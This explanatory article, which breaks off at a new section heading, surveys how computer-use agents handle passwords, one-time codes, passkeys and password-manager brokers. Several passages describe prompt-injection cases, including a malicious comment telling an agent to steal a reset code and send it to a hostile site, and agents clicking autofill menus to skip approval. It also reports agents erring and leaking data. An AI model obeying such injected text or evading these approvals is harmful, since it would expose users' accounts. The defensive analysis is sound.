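# How computer-use agents should handle passwords, one-time codes and authentication prompts

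## Passwords, one-time codes and what a computer-use agent can see

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a browser or computer by reading the screen or page and then clicking and typing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer such models, and people use them to fill out forms, test software and complete tasks on websites. Many of those website tasks require an account, so the agent reaches a sign-in page that may require a password, a six-digit code from a text message or a tap on a phone.

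The makers of these agents disagree about what should happen at that point. Some want the user to enter every secret. Others let a password manager fill secrets in where the model can't see them, let the agent read and enter codes with the user's permission, or give the agent its own credentials. A single company may take different approaches for different products and actions. The disagreement depends on what an agent takes in when it reads a screen and what each kind of login secret allows its holder to do.

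### How the agent works

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how a computer-use agent works. The developer's application sends the model a task and a list of available actions. The model replies with one or more actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at a given pixel or typing a given string. The application, rather than the model, carries these out on a real or virtual machine and returns the results, including an image if the model requested a screenshot. The model reads the image and chooses its next actions, and this repeats until it replies without requesting any.

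Google's *Computer use* describes the same loop, in which each request includes the user's prompt and a current screenshot. OpenAI's developer guide adds two variants. The application can return the page's text and a list of its buttons and fields, or the model can write a short script that operates the browser. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, adds that some agents work through accessibility interfaces, which provide screen readers with a description of the software.

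Claude can also return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Because a single reply can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to approve consequential steps to check before each action. One reply could, for example, enter a one-time code and submit it.

### Where the contents of the screen go

An agent can't view a page without also seeing any private information displayed on it. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for its browser extension, explains that everything visible in a tab where Claude is working is captured in screenshots and becomes part of the conversation. The desktop tool captures the full display, so its screenshots also include any message preview in the corner. The model can zoom in on text that is too small to read.

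Passwords and codes can also end up in data sent to the model provider and in the developer's own logs. OpenAI tells developers that its software kit sends page text or screenshots to OpenAI, and that switching off storage for a request does not remove every form of retention. It advises them to keep credentials out of both the text and the screenshots. Anthropic recommends that developers log every action, and its sample code writes each action's parameters into that log. For a typing action, the parameter is the typed string, so a password typed by the model would appear in the log as plain text even though the web page shows only dots.

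Screenshots also stay in the conversation. One setup Anthropic suggests keeps the last three images and clears older ones every 25 turns, so a code that appeared briefly on screen can go back to the provider with many later requests.

Consumer products keep their own records. Sessions in the Claude side panel stay in the user's history, and Anthropic can retain a copy of the screenshot that its automatic safety check examined. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product since withdrawn, stated that chats and screenshots stayed until the user deleted them and could remain on OpenAI's systems for up to 90 days after that. It also stated that a limited number of staff and contractors could open them for purposes such as abuse investigations. For its current product, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into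 the conversation.

The harm such a record can do depends on how long the secret in it stays valid. A one-time code in last week's log has expired, but a password in the same log works until somebody changes it.

### Passwords, texted codes and push prompts

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which federal agencies follow and other organisations may adopt voluntarily. The rules group proofs of identity by whether they are something the user knows, has or is. Two proofs from different groups count as two factors.

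A password is the same string at every login, so anyone who records it can use it again. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the chapter on individual login methods, requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone and eight for one used with a second factor. It also requires sites to let password managers fill the field, and recommends a button that displays the password during typing. The button helps people catch mistakes, but when an agent is using the computer, a displayed password appears in the next screenshot.

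With a texted code, the site sends a random number of at least six digits to the user's phone, and the user copies it into the login page. NIST requires the site to accept the code only once and only within ten minutes. NIST also classes text messages and phone calls as a restricted method, so a site that uses them has to offer an alternative, warn its users and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable.

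Temoshok and colleagues are stricter about email, which they forbid as a channel for login codes because a password alone may open the mailbox and because messages can be intercepted or rerouted. Many commercial sites still email these codes, and OpenAI's standard sign-in settings include them.

With a push prompt, the user approves the login from a notification on their phone instead of copying a code. Attackers who already had a password learned to send repeated requests until a tired user approved one. NIST now requires the user to transfer a number from one device to the other, and rejects prompts that need only an approval, even if the user is supposed to compare two numbers first.

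### Codes from an authenticator app

An authenticator app produces its codes without receiving any message. The usual standard, TOTP (time-based one-time password), works as follows:

code = Truncate( HMAC( K, ⌊t / 30⌋ ) ) mod 1,000,000

Here K is a secret key that the site and the app have shared since set-up, and t is the time in seconds since the start of 1970. Dividing t by 30 and rounding down gives a number that changes every half minute. HMAC, a keyed hash function, combines that number with the key to produce a long output from which the key can't feasibly be recovered. The truncation step takes a shorter number from this output, and the last six digits of that number are the code. The site repeats the calculation using its own clock, which shows about the same time, and checks that the codes match.

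A random guess at a six-digit code has about a one in a million chance of success. NIST requires sites to disable the method after at most 100 consecutive failures, so an attacker who uses every attempt has about a one in 10,000 chance. The chance is somewhat higher if the site also accepts codes from the 30-second periods just before and after the current one, to allow for slow typing and clock drift.

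The formula uses only a key and the time, not the site's address, the browser or the purpose of the login. Anyone who obtains the code before it expires can therefore use it from anywhere. NIST does not classify any typed code as "phishing-resistant", because a fraudulent site can collect the code from its victim and pass it to the real site within seconds. Texted codes have the same weakness. The code also does not identify whether the user, the user's agent or a thief typed it into the genuine site.

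The key K needs more care than any one-time code because it can generate every later code. Sites usually display it at set-up as a QR code for the phone to scan, so a screenshot of that page captures the key.

### Passkeys and phishing-resistant login

A passkey closes this gap by putting the site's address into the calculation. It consists of two matching cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the user's device, on a hardware security key or in an encrypted store that syncs between devices, and OpenAI's help page on passkeys lists the usual ways to unlock it: a fingerprint, a face scan, a PIN or a touch. The site keeps only the public key. At login the site sends a fresh random challenge and the device returns

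signature = Sign( private key, challenge + site address )

With a passkey, the browser supplies the site's address, so the protection doesn't depend on the user's alertness. On a lookalike site, the browser finds no passkey for that address. Even if it somehow produced a signature, the signature would contain the wrong address and the real site would reject it. Passkeys also don't display any digits that someone could read out or copy.

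A passkey ties the login to the right site, but it does not establish who is operating the browser. If the agent is on the genuine page and the user unlocks the passkey, the login succeeds and the agent continues inside the account. Some logins require a physical action each time as a presence check, and people disagree about whether an agent may perform it.

Official guidance strongly favours this kind of login. Temoshok and colleagues define three levels of assurance. The middle level requires two factors, and every site at that level must offer at least one phishing-resistant option. Federal agencies must use this level whenever they put personal information online, and they must require their own staff, contractors and partners to use phishing-resistant login. The top level allows only phishing-resistant login and requires a key that cannot leave its hardware, which rules out passkeys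 that sync.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026) also announced an optional setting for people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists, dissidents and elected officials. According to its help page, *Advanced Account Security*, the setting turns off password login, sign-in codes sent by email or text, and account recovery by email. Users can sign in only with passkeys or security keys, and sessions are shorter. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI made the setting compulsory for individual members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme who use its most capable and permissive cybersecurity models. The setting governs logins to ChatGPT accounts, not what an agent does at other sites, but it is good evidence of how one large maker of agents rates emailed and texted codes when the stakes are high.

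### What a second factor adds

A second authentication factor adds much security only if stealing the first does not help an attacker steal the second. Suppose an attacker has a one per cent chance of getting a user's password and a one per cent chance of getting access to the user's phone. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is one in 10,000. If a single break-in yields both, the chance is one in 100, and the second factor has added a step to the login but very little security.

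Temoshok and colleagues apply this principle in their rule for codes that arrive by a separate channel. The channel may end on the same device as the login, provided that no information passes between the two on that device unless the person logging in takes part. An agent that reads a code in the messages window and types it into the browser window passes information between them. The guidelines don't specify whether a user who gave permission an hour earlier counts as taking part. Their protections aren't meant to cover the willful sharing of credentials, which suggests that a user who gives an agent both proofs should not expect much help from the rules.

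A successful login starts a session, the signed-in state that a site keeps afterwards. The browser usually stores it as a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends with each request. Whoever controls that browser can act as the user without further proof. NIST recommends that sessions last no more than 30 days at the lowest level of assurance and 24 hours at the middle level, where it also recommends ending them after an hour of inactivity. At the highest level, it requires sessions to end within 12 hours. In OpenAI's cloud browser, the user types credentials into a secure form that the model cannot read, but the technology news site Notebookcheck pointed out that the session remains afterwards. Keeping a password from the model prevents the model from leaking it, but does not restrict what the agent can do in an account that is already open.

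### The inbox as a route to other accounts

Most sites let users reset a forgotten password, and many send the reset link or code by email. On those sites, anyone who can read the user's mailbox can set a new password. An account is therefore only as secure as the weaker of its login and its recovery procedure.

The NIST ban on emailed login codes does not close this route, since it exempts codes for account recovery. OpenAI says it disables recovery by email and text under Advanced Account Security because an attacker who has taken over a mailbox or phone number may use it to get into the ChatGPT account. Users of the setting rely on backup passkeys and recovery keys instead. An account unlocks only 48 hours after someone enters a recovery key, and support staff cannot reset a password or restore routine access. These drawbacks help explain why the setting is optional and why ordinary sites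 keep using email.

Permission to read email therefore gives an agent much more access than it sounds. In his essay *Agentic Email*, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) worries that an agent with access to the mailbox could intercept a password reset and so hand over the account. By February 2026 he had heard of no major breach like this, and he acknowledged that he might be alarmist.

The worry depends on prompt injection, which is text in a page, email or file that an agent treats as an instruction although its user did not give it. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page through the same input, as text or images, and nothing in that input reliably marks which words the model should obey. Kim and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no contact with the agent and leaves instructions in material that the agent will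 later retrieve. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in such content even when they conflict with the user's own. In an example from OpenAI, an agent looking for a restaurant comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile site. Researchers have demonstrated an attack of this type on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

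Fowler describes reducing the exposure by giving the agent read-only access to the mail and no internet connection, and having it write proposed replies to a plain text file for a person to review. Hostile text can still mislead the agent, but the agent cannot send anything out. It also cannot log in for the user, which is often the whole task a computer-use agent is given.

### Requesting, entering and relaying a code

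Arguments about agents and one-time codes often treat three acts as one.

An agent *requests* a code when it presses the button that makes a site send one. The request itself reveals no secret, but it may start a password reset that the user didn't want. An agent that also reads the inbox can act on the message before the user notices it.

An agent *enters* a code when it types the digits into the site that issued them, to complete a login the user asked for. Unless other software does the typing, the code has to pass through the model's context, which creates copies of it. OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting data, and to keep the user in control of it.

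An agent *relays* a code when it passes the digits to anyone or anything else, such as a different website, an email address or a person in a chat. Some relays are innocent, as when a user wants the code for a shared family account forwarded to a spouse, but others are theft. The digits don't identify the site the code is for, so the agent can't use them to tell the two apart. It has to judge by where the code is going and who asked to send it there.

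## The view that the person should enter every secret

The most cautious approach is takeover, in which the agent stops and the person operates the browser for a step. At a sign-in page, the person types the password and any code, and the agent then continues inside the account.

### The case for takeover

An agent can't leak a secret it never received. If the agent takes no screenshots while the user types a password, no copy ends up in the model's context or the developer's logs. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it holds even if an attacker gains full control of the agent through prompt injection.

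Takeover also lets the user see what they are authorising. The site's address is on the screen, and the message containing a code often names the site and the purpose. Someone who asked an agent to book a train and then receives a reset code for their bank can tell that something is wrong. An agent might notice the same mismatch, but hostile text that led it to request the code could also mislead it about the code's purpose.

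The practice also fits existing rules. A user who copies a code by hand clearly takes part in moving it to the login page, as NIST requires when the code and the page are on the same device. Websites don't have to change anything, because they receive the password and code in the usual way.

### From Operator to the cloud browser

OpenAI introduced takeover with Operator, a browser agent released to some US subscribers on 23 January 2025. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the agent was trained to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs. Operator did not collect or screenshot what the user entered during a takeover.

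OpenAI adopted this rule as a precaution, since the model could already use a password. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test, run before the company added safeguards, in which the prompt contained an email address and password for a DNA supplier's website. The model reached the upload page in all ten attempts.

Takeover was one of several safeguards. Operator asked for confirmation before it sent an email or placed an order, and it declined banking transactions. On email sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI had reason to want a person watching, because the model without safeguards made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks, five of them hard to undo or possibly severe. One was an email to the wrong recipient.

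These safeguards relied partly on the model to recognise when it needed the user. In a test on 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases that required it. The test measured confirmations rather than takeovers, but a model trained to hand over control at sign-in pages could also sometimes fail to do so. Such a lapse does little harm if the user never gave the agent the password, because the agent has nothing to type. But if the agent can read the user's inbox, it could find a one-time code sent there and enter it without the user.

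OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and kept takeover. At launch, the company said it did not collect or store passwords or other data users entered during takeover, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent*. The handover back to the agent did not always work, and OpenAI warned that the agent might have to restart its run or ask the user to step in again.

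The successor, a cloud browser, was at first stricter than takeover. In July 2026 OpenAI limited it to public pages. It accepted no credentials and did not work with password managers, so a task stopped when a site required a login, even if the user was there and willing to help.

That changed on 25 August, when OpenAI added a sign-in form, as reported in Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. According to OpenAI, the agent now pauses when it reaches a supported sign-in page, and a separate model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user can then review the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page before typing anything. The credentials go straight to the remote browser, and the agent resumes once the login succeeds. OpenAI promises that the model cannot see the username and password typed there,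 but does not mention the one-time code.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic leave to the user

Across several products, OpenAI tells users never to put credentials in the chat. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to enter them only in the browser, in line with the cloud browser's instructions. A password pasted into the chat bypasses the secure form, so the protection depends on users following the rule.

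OpenAI is also cautious about steps that change who controls an account or a computer. Its coding agent, Codex, can operate Mac applications, but OpenAI does not let it authenticate as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts. The company advises users to avoid tasks that need secrets unless they are present and can approve each step, and to stay present when a task involves account, payment or credential settings.

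The cloud browser has a somewhat looser rule for payments. It asks for confirmation in the chat before making a payment or another commitment that is hard to reverse. It still doesn't support some sign-in and transaction steps, so the user has to take over or finish the task at those points. Confirmation gives the user a veto, but the agent still performs the approved action, which the user would perform in a takeover.

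Anthropic's written rules for Claude in Chrome, its browser extension, look stricter. They prohibit Claude from entering sensitive data or bypassing CAPTCHAs. They make an exception for logins that the password manager 1Password fills in without showing the secrets to the model. The product page, *Claude in Chrome*, advises people to avoid banking, health records and "anything involving credentials".

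How the ban works in practice is less clear. The help page that prohibits entering sensitive data also lists "entering sensitive information" among the actions that need the user's confirmation. A user can't tell from these two rules whether Claude will refuse to type a password or ask first. TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension* describes a project with many tabs in which the reviewer did not have to supervise "even the password submissions". That could mean that Claude typed the passwords or that the browser filled them in. Either way, the logins went ahead without the pause that makes takeover useful.

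The extension also works in the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to many accounts. If the user typed a password days earlier for another purpose, the agent doesn't need to hand over control for a login, and the user loses that chance to consider what the agent is about to do. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. In the newer version of the extension's side panel, Claude by default screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval.

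Accounts left signed in were already a problem with Operator. In February 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described a demonstration in which Operator leaked a private email address from an account the user had signed in to. Willison worried that Operator kept cookies between sessions by default and that users would forget to erase them.

### Meta's filter on incoming email

Even when the user takes over at the sign-in page, an agent can obtain secrets through the user's inbox. Meta tried to prevent this when it launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026.

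According to *验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (凤凰网 (Ifeng), 2026), a Chinese report on agents and verification codes, Meta said at the launch that Muse's email connector filtered out one-time codes, password reset links and login links. This was meant to keep the agent from using them to get into the user's other accounts. The filter is stricter than takeover because it applies before the model reads the message. A hijacked agent could still press a site's "forgot password" button, but it would not receive the reset link through the connector.

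The filter matches the approach described by Meta's Tarek Sheasha in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026). Meta designed Muse assuming that the agent may be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated part of a cloud computer, does not see real credentials, and contacts the outside world through a checking component that it cannot override. Sheasha acknowledges that letting software run unattended with staff inboxes "didn't always work out as planned" during development. Meta also offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, so it evidently does not consider the model's own resistance sufficient.

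Codes and links come in many formats, so a filter will probably miss some messages that contain them and remove some harmless ones. A filter on the email connector wouldn't cover a mailbox that the agent opened as an ordinary web page, and it would also block codes that the user would gladly let the agent have.

Users can also limit which messages reach the agent. By the end of November 2026, Muse could have its own email address (Bell, 2026, *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*). People can send particular messages to that address without giving Muse access to their whole inbox.

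### When the agent has led the person to a false page

Takeover protects the secret from the agent, but not from the site. If the agent has followed hostile text to a lookalike page, the user may type a password and a code into it.

A user may be less likely to spot a fake page during a takeover than when browsing alone. Someone who types a bank's address or opens a bookmark knows how they reached the page. In a takeover, the user arrives mid-task at a page the agent chose. They expect a login form, and the request comes from an assistant they trust.

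OpenAI's phishing check and address preview respond directly to this problem. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that the check also covers where the credentials will go. Because the check uses a model that is not carrying out the task, it should help the user if the model doing the task has been misled. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the safeguards do not eliminate every risk, and it gives no figure there for how many false pages the check catches.

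A passkey would be stronger protection, because it does not work on a lookalike site. But many passkeys are stored on the user's own device, while the cloud browser runs on a remote computer. OpenAI's sign-in instructions for the cloud browser mention passwords and codes but not passkeys. Takeover in a remote browser may therefore lead people to use the kinds of login that are easiest to phish.

This view assumes that the user reads each request before entering a secret. People who receive many requests often stop reading them. Typing a password takes more effort than clicking "approve", but people also type passwords out of habit. OpenAI reduces the number of requests by keeping the user signed in for later tasks, but this also gives the agent access to the open account for longer.

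### When nobody is there to take over

The most common practical complaint is that takeover interrupts work people wanted to hand off. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that take on continuing responsibilities. Ifeng recounts that in late September 2026 a user asked a dot to handle travel arrangements, and the travel site emailed a login code. The user had already given the dot access to the mailbox, but it did not read or enter the code, and the user had to finish the login.

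The delay can be much longer than the few seconds it takes to type six digits. If the user is asleep or in a meeting, a texted code will expire and the agent will have to request another later. Sites with stricter security will also interrupt the agent more often. On a site that follows NIST's one-day limit for sessions at the middle level of assurance, a task that runs every morning needs a new login almost every day.

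Defenders of takeover can reply that most errands can wait, and that the cloud browser lets people take over from a phone. A user can also sign in at the start and leave the agent to work in the open session, though this helps less when a site asks for a new code partway through, such as before a purchase. OpenAI recommends using a connected app when one supports the task. This can avoid the sign-in page, but many sites have no such app.

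Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, explained in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that makes computer-use agents productive can also endanger their users. Having the account's owner perform the step is worth a delay of some hours for a bank transfer or a password change, but the same delay can outweigh the protection for a routine login to a travel site. On 8 November 2026 OpenAI relaxed the rule for dots, which can now enter login codes sent to a connected mailbox with the user's permission.

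## The view that a password manager should fill secrets out of the model's sight

A credential broker is software that holds secrets and enters them for an agent without showing them to the model. Password managers already store people's logins and fill them into web pages, so they are the obvious candidates. When the agent reaches a sign-in page, it requests a login from the password manager, which fills in the form while the page is hidden from the model.

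### The case for a credential broker

With a broker, as with takeover, the agent has no password to reveal, but the user doesn't have to type anything. Anthropic notes in an engineering post on containing agents that keeping credentials out of the agent's environment guards against both attackers and a model that finds an unexpected route to its goal.

Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of the password manager 1Password, said in a launch announcement that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted that users should be able to let an agent use a credential without letting the agent see it.

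A broker also helps with lookalike pages, which are a weakness of takeover. However convincing a page looks, a password manager fills in a login only if the page's address matches the one saved with that login. This gives ordinary passwords some of the protection that passkeys have.

This protection is incomplete because the user can still override the password manager's check that the page's address matches the saved one. If a login doesn't come up, 1Password advises users to edit the saved address to match the sign-in page. This fixes the problem on the genuine site, but on a lookalike it would remove the protection.

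1Password built its first version for developers. In October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on Secure Agentic Autofill, which served agents running in remote browsers hosted by Browserbase. The version for Claude followed on 16 July 2026. By October, 1Password was promoting a wider product, 1Password for Agents, with a graphic showing the logos of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity. Ofonagoro (2026) cautioned in *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* that users still face privacy and access risks.

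### How 1Password signs Claude in

Suppose a user asks Claude to sign in to Amazon and check the status of their latest order. The user must first pair the Claude desktop app with the 1Password desktop app. Any program on the computer could pose as Claude, so 1Password checks the app's code signature, a cryptographic seal that identifies its publisher. The signature must be valid, the app must be on 1Password's list of trusted partners, and the publisher must be Anthropic's verified Apple developer team. The user then confirms the pairing, and 1Password remembers it.

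Pairing alone doesn't give Claude access to any logins. Each time Claude starts a new agent session, its app declares an identifier for the session, and 1Password issues cryptographic keys tied to that identifier. Every later request must include proof that the sender holds those keys. This proof matters in the browser because 1Password assumes that any other extension might try to contact its own. Tying the keys to a session also keeps agents apart, since a login approved for one session is invisible to the others.

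At the Amazon sign-in page, Claude sends a request that describes what it is trying to do and may include a short reason. Hostile text could have influenced that request, so 1Password treats every field as untrusted. It uses the fields only to look for matching logins and to inform the user. The prompt shows them as plain text, so a request can't imitate 1Password's buttons or warnings. A false but plausible reason could still persuade the user to approve the request.

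The prompt appears in 1Password's desktop app, outside the web page, with the matching login already selected. The user can approve it, choose a different one or refuse. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* adds that the user confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint. The agent can't supply a fingerprint, even if it can click any button on the screen.

1Password then sends only the approved login from the vault to its browser extension. The two programs encrypt the message, so the software that carries it between them can't read it. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. All of this happens on the user's Mac, without the secret passing through either company's servers.

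The extension fills the login only if the page matches a website saved with that login. The password is briefly in the page, where an agent might capture it, so Claude stops reading the page until 1Password reports a result. Meanwhile, 1Password fills the fields, submits the form and checks whether the submission succeeded. If not, 1Password clears every value it filled before Claude resumes reading.

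1Password describes no mechanism of its own for blocking Claude's view while secrets are filled in, so this step seems to rely on Anthropic's software. 1Password's documentation explains the design in detail but reports no test results.

Claude learns the title of the approved login, the username or email address, the websites saved with it and whether the fill succeeded. The extension destroys its copy of the login when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes or after nine hours, whichever comes first. 1Password also records each approval in the account's usage history, which the user can check.

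### Codes, passkeys and the limits of the beta

1Password for Claude is still in beta and works only on Macs and with paid Claude plans. Organisations on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans have to switch it on. 1Password's business customers also need an administrator's permission.

It can fill one-time codes from an authenticator app as well as passwords, if the user has saved the app's secret key in 1Password. It doesn't fetch codes that a site sends by text or email, so a login that needs one still requires the user or an agent with access to the messages. Buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work. It also doesn't support passkeys, so, like OpenAI's sign-in form, it steers people away from the login method that best resists phishing.

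Keeping the password and the authenticator key in the same vault also weakens the second factor. Someone who breaks into the vault gets both, and one approval can release both to the same session. The code still protects against a thief who learned the password elsewhere, for example from a breach at the website.

### Why 1Password hides its own buttons

For convenience, password managers show a menu of matching accounts when someone clicks on a login field, and a second click fills one in. An agent that controls the browser can click on that menu too, which would fill in the password without the prompt, the fingerprint check or the pause.

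While an agent is driving a tab, 1Password's Agentic Mode removes the extension's suggestions, notifications and offers to save passwords from the page. The agent can then reach 1Password only through the approval process. Researchers have demonstrated the danger by taking over a 1Password vault through an AI browser.

Agentic Mode is on by default, even for people who have never connected 1Password to Claude. It makes it harder for users to keep working while the agent does. 1Password's security documentation says the mode applies only to the tab that the agent controls, but its help page warns that users can't fill logins on other websites either until they close Claude's tab group.

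The mode also covers only 1Password. Many people keep some passwords in the browser itself, and hiding 1Password's menu does not hide other password menus. Someone who relies on a broker should check what else in the browser can fill a login.

### Muse keeps credentials outside the agent's cell

1Password for Claude needs a person nearby to approve each request. Meta wanted Muse to work unattended, so the cloud computer the agent runs on has to keep credentials away from it without a person's help.

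Sheasha describes that computer as two isolated security domains. The agent runs in a container called the runtime cell, with the user's files and every program the agent starts. Sensitive services, including the credential service, run outside the cell. The cell has its own file system, and administrator rights inside it don't extend to the host machine. An attacker who took complete control of the agent would still have to break out of the cell to reach the stored credentials.

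According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, Muse uses surrogate tokens in place of raw credentials. In designs like this, the agent puts the token in its request, and software outside the cell replaces it with the real credential as the request goes out. A stolen token should be useless to anyone who can't send requests through that software.

A hijacked agent can still do harm without reading the credential if the system attaches it to a harmful message or purchase that the agent requests. In Muse, a component called Sentinel checks contact with the outside world and is meant to catch such requests. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel compares each outgoing action with the user's existing policies and prompts the user if none applies.

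Mathrubhumi also reports that prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before launch. Those results support Meta's decision to isolate the credentials, because isolation protects them even when the model is fooled. The results also show why isolation alone isn't enough. At launch, Meta (2026) announced that 1Password support was coming, so that Muse could use people's existing logins.

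### Copilot Studio signs in with nobody watching

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own agents, goes furthest in removing the person from the login. The person who sets up the agent enters a username, a password, and the website or desktop application they belong to. Microsoft encrypts the password and stores it on its own platform, or the business can keep it in Azure Key Vault, a separate service for secrets. When a sign-in prompt appears during a run, the agent uses the stored login without asking anyone.

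In a blog post on the feature, Microsoft gives the example of an agent that logs in to a supplier's portal every night and updates a desktop accounting system. Waking an employee to approve the same login each night would add little safety, and the employee would soon approve it without looking. Microsoft states that the credentials are never exposed to the model, but it explains how this works in much less detail than 1Password does. For instance, it doesn't say what the agent can see while the password is being filled.

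Businesses have to make up for the missing approval by setting limits in advance. Copilot Studio ties each login to a domain, although a maker can use a wildcard that covers every subdomain. By default the agent may operate on any website or application, but a maker can restrict it to a list. The restriction stops the agent from acting on other sites but not from opening them. Microsoft also recommends a dedicated machine and a user account with only the permissions the task needs.

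After a run, an administrator can replay it from screenshots and see which credentials the agent used. This helps people find out what went wrong, but only after the agent has acted.

Access can spread even when a password stays secret. By default, Copilot Studio runs an agent with the maker's access to the machine, and Microsoft warns that anyone who uses a shared agent can act with that access. A colleague could therefore use a system they have no right to enter without learning a password. Microsoft also offers a setting that requires each user to supply their own credentials for the machine. These details come from preview documentation, which Microsoft says may change.

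### Saved logins in dots

OpenAI adopted brokers gradually. Its cloud browser did not support password managers at first, but according to Notebookcheck, the sign-in form added in August did. Dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026), gained sign-in with saved logins on 2 December.

According to the release notes for that day, reproduced in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a dot can sign in to supported websites with the user's approval. It can use a login from OpenAI's own ChatGPT Password Manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on an iPhone or Android phone. The change will affect many people because OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on the same day (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

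Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, explains how sign-in works with 1Password. The user picks a saved login in 1Password, checks the website's address there and approves. OpenAI promises that the model doesn't see the password. Xcelcor found no help page for ChatGPT Password Manager and no instructions for the managers built into phones, so it is less clear how sign-in works with those. OpenAI also hasn't published a list of supported websites.

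The arrangement differs from 1Password for Claude in where the password goes. Claude works in a browser on the user's Mac, so the password needn't reach Anthropic. A dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so a password filled into a page there has to reach one of those computers. The model may never see it, but the user has to trust OpenAI's systems as well as the password manager. With ChatGPT Password Manager, OpenAI supplies both the agent and the software that is supposed to keep secrets from it.

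Once the user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the site's session expires, so it doesn't need approval for each visit. Users can end the session earlier by clearing the site's cookies in the cloud browser's settings. They can also have the dot ask before it opens new sites, and OpenAI advises against the setting that always lets it open them.

### The risks 1Password accepts

1Password publishes a list of risks that its integration with Claude doesn't remove. The list is a useful check on the claim that an agent can log in safely if it never sees the password.

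1Password can't protect a Mac that an attacker already controls. Malicious software running with the user's own rights could interfere with the process without administrator access. A person typing a password by hand faces largely the same risk, so the broker doesn't make matters much worse.

1Password also has to trust the Claude app after pairing. It can verify that the app is genuine, but not that the app reports its sessions accurately. A compromised version could send false requests. The user would still see a prompt for each one, but this last defence is weak if a false request arrives when the user expects a real one.

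Once 1Password submits the form, the website and any script running on that page have access to the password. A person who typed the password would face the same risk. Submitting at once and clearing failed attempts reduce how long the password is on the page, but a malicious script needs very little time to copy it.

The last risk on the list is that the agent acts inside the signed-in session. Unlike a compromised Mac or a malicious script, this happens every time the product works as intended. 1Password's guarantees cover how it stores, approves, delivers and fills credentials, but Claude's behavior after the login depends on Anthropic's safeguards.

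### A hidden password still opens the whole account

The user who wanted to know about an Amazon order approved a login for that purpose, but the website opens an ordinary session that isn't limited to it. Whoever controls the browser may be able to place orders, change the delivery address or read years of purchases. If hostile text misleads the agent at that point, the attacker doesn't need the password to do these things.

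Hiding the password still reduces the harm. A stolen password works from any computer and may open other accounts where the user reused it. An attacker who can only steer the agent has to act through the agent's browser, in the logged-in account, before the session ends. The session may last long enough to empty a gift-card balance or copy private messages. The attacker might also change the account's email address or password, and so keep control after the session ends.

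1Password's nine-hour limit doesn't close this gap, because it applies to the extension's copy of the login. After the password is deleted from memory, the agent stays signed in for as long as the website allows, which can be weeks.

Many websites ask for the password again before a sensitive change, which gives the user another chance to notice a problem. A broker could weaken that check by filling the password again without asking the user. 1Password promises a new prompt for each new request, but its extension keeps an approved login ready for the rest of the session. The documentation doesn't make clear whether filling the same login again requires another fingerprint scan.

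Makers of agents therefore combine brokers with other rules. OpenAI lets a dot sign in with a saved login but requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. Dots, like the cloud browser, are meant to ask before making a payment. These rules are weaker than hiding the password from the model because, like Operator's confirmations, they work only if the agent or a separate check recognises a sensitive action.

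Payments show how a user's approval could more closely match what the agent does. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay without seeing the user's card number. Before each purchase, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. Wallet gives the merchant a substitute for the card details. The user's approval covers one purchase at a stated price, whereas approving a saved login gives the agent access to everything in the account.

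## The view that an agent may read and enter codes with permission

A more permissive view is that an agent may copy the emailed and texted codes that 1Password for Claude can't fetch, if the user has agreed.

### The case for delegating the code

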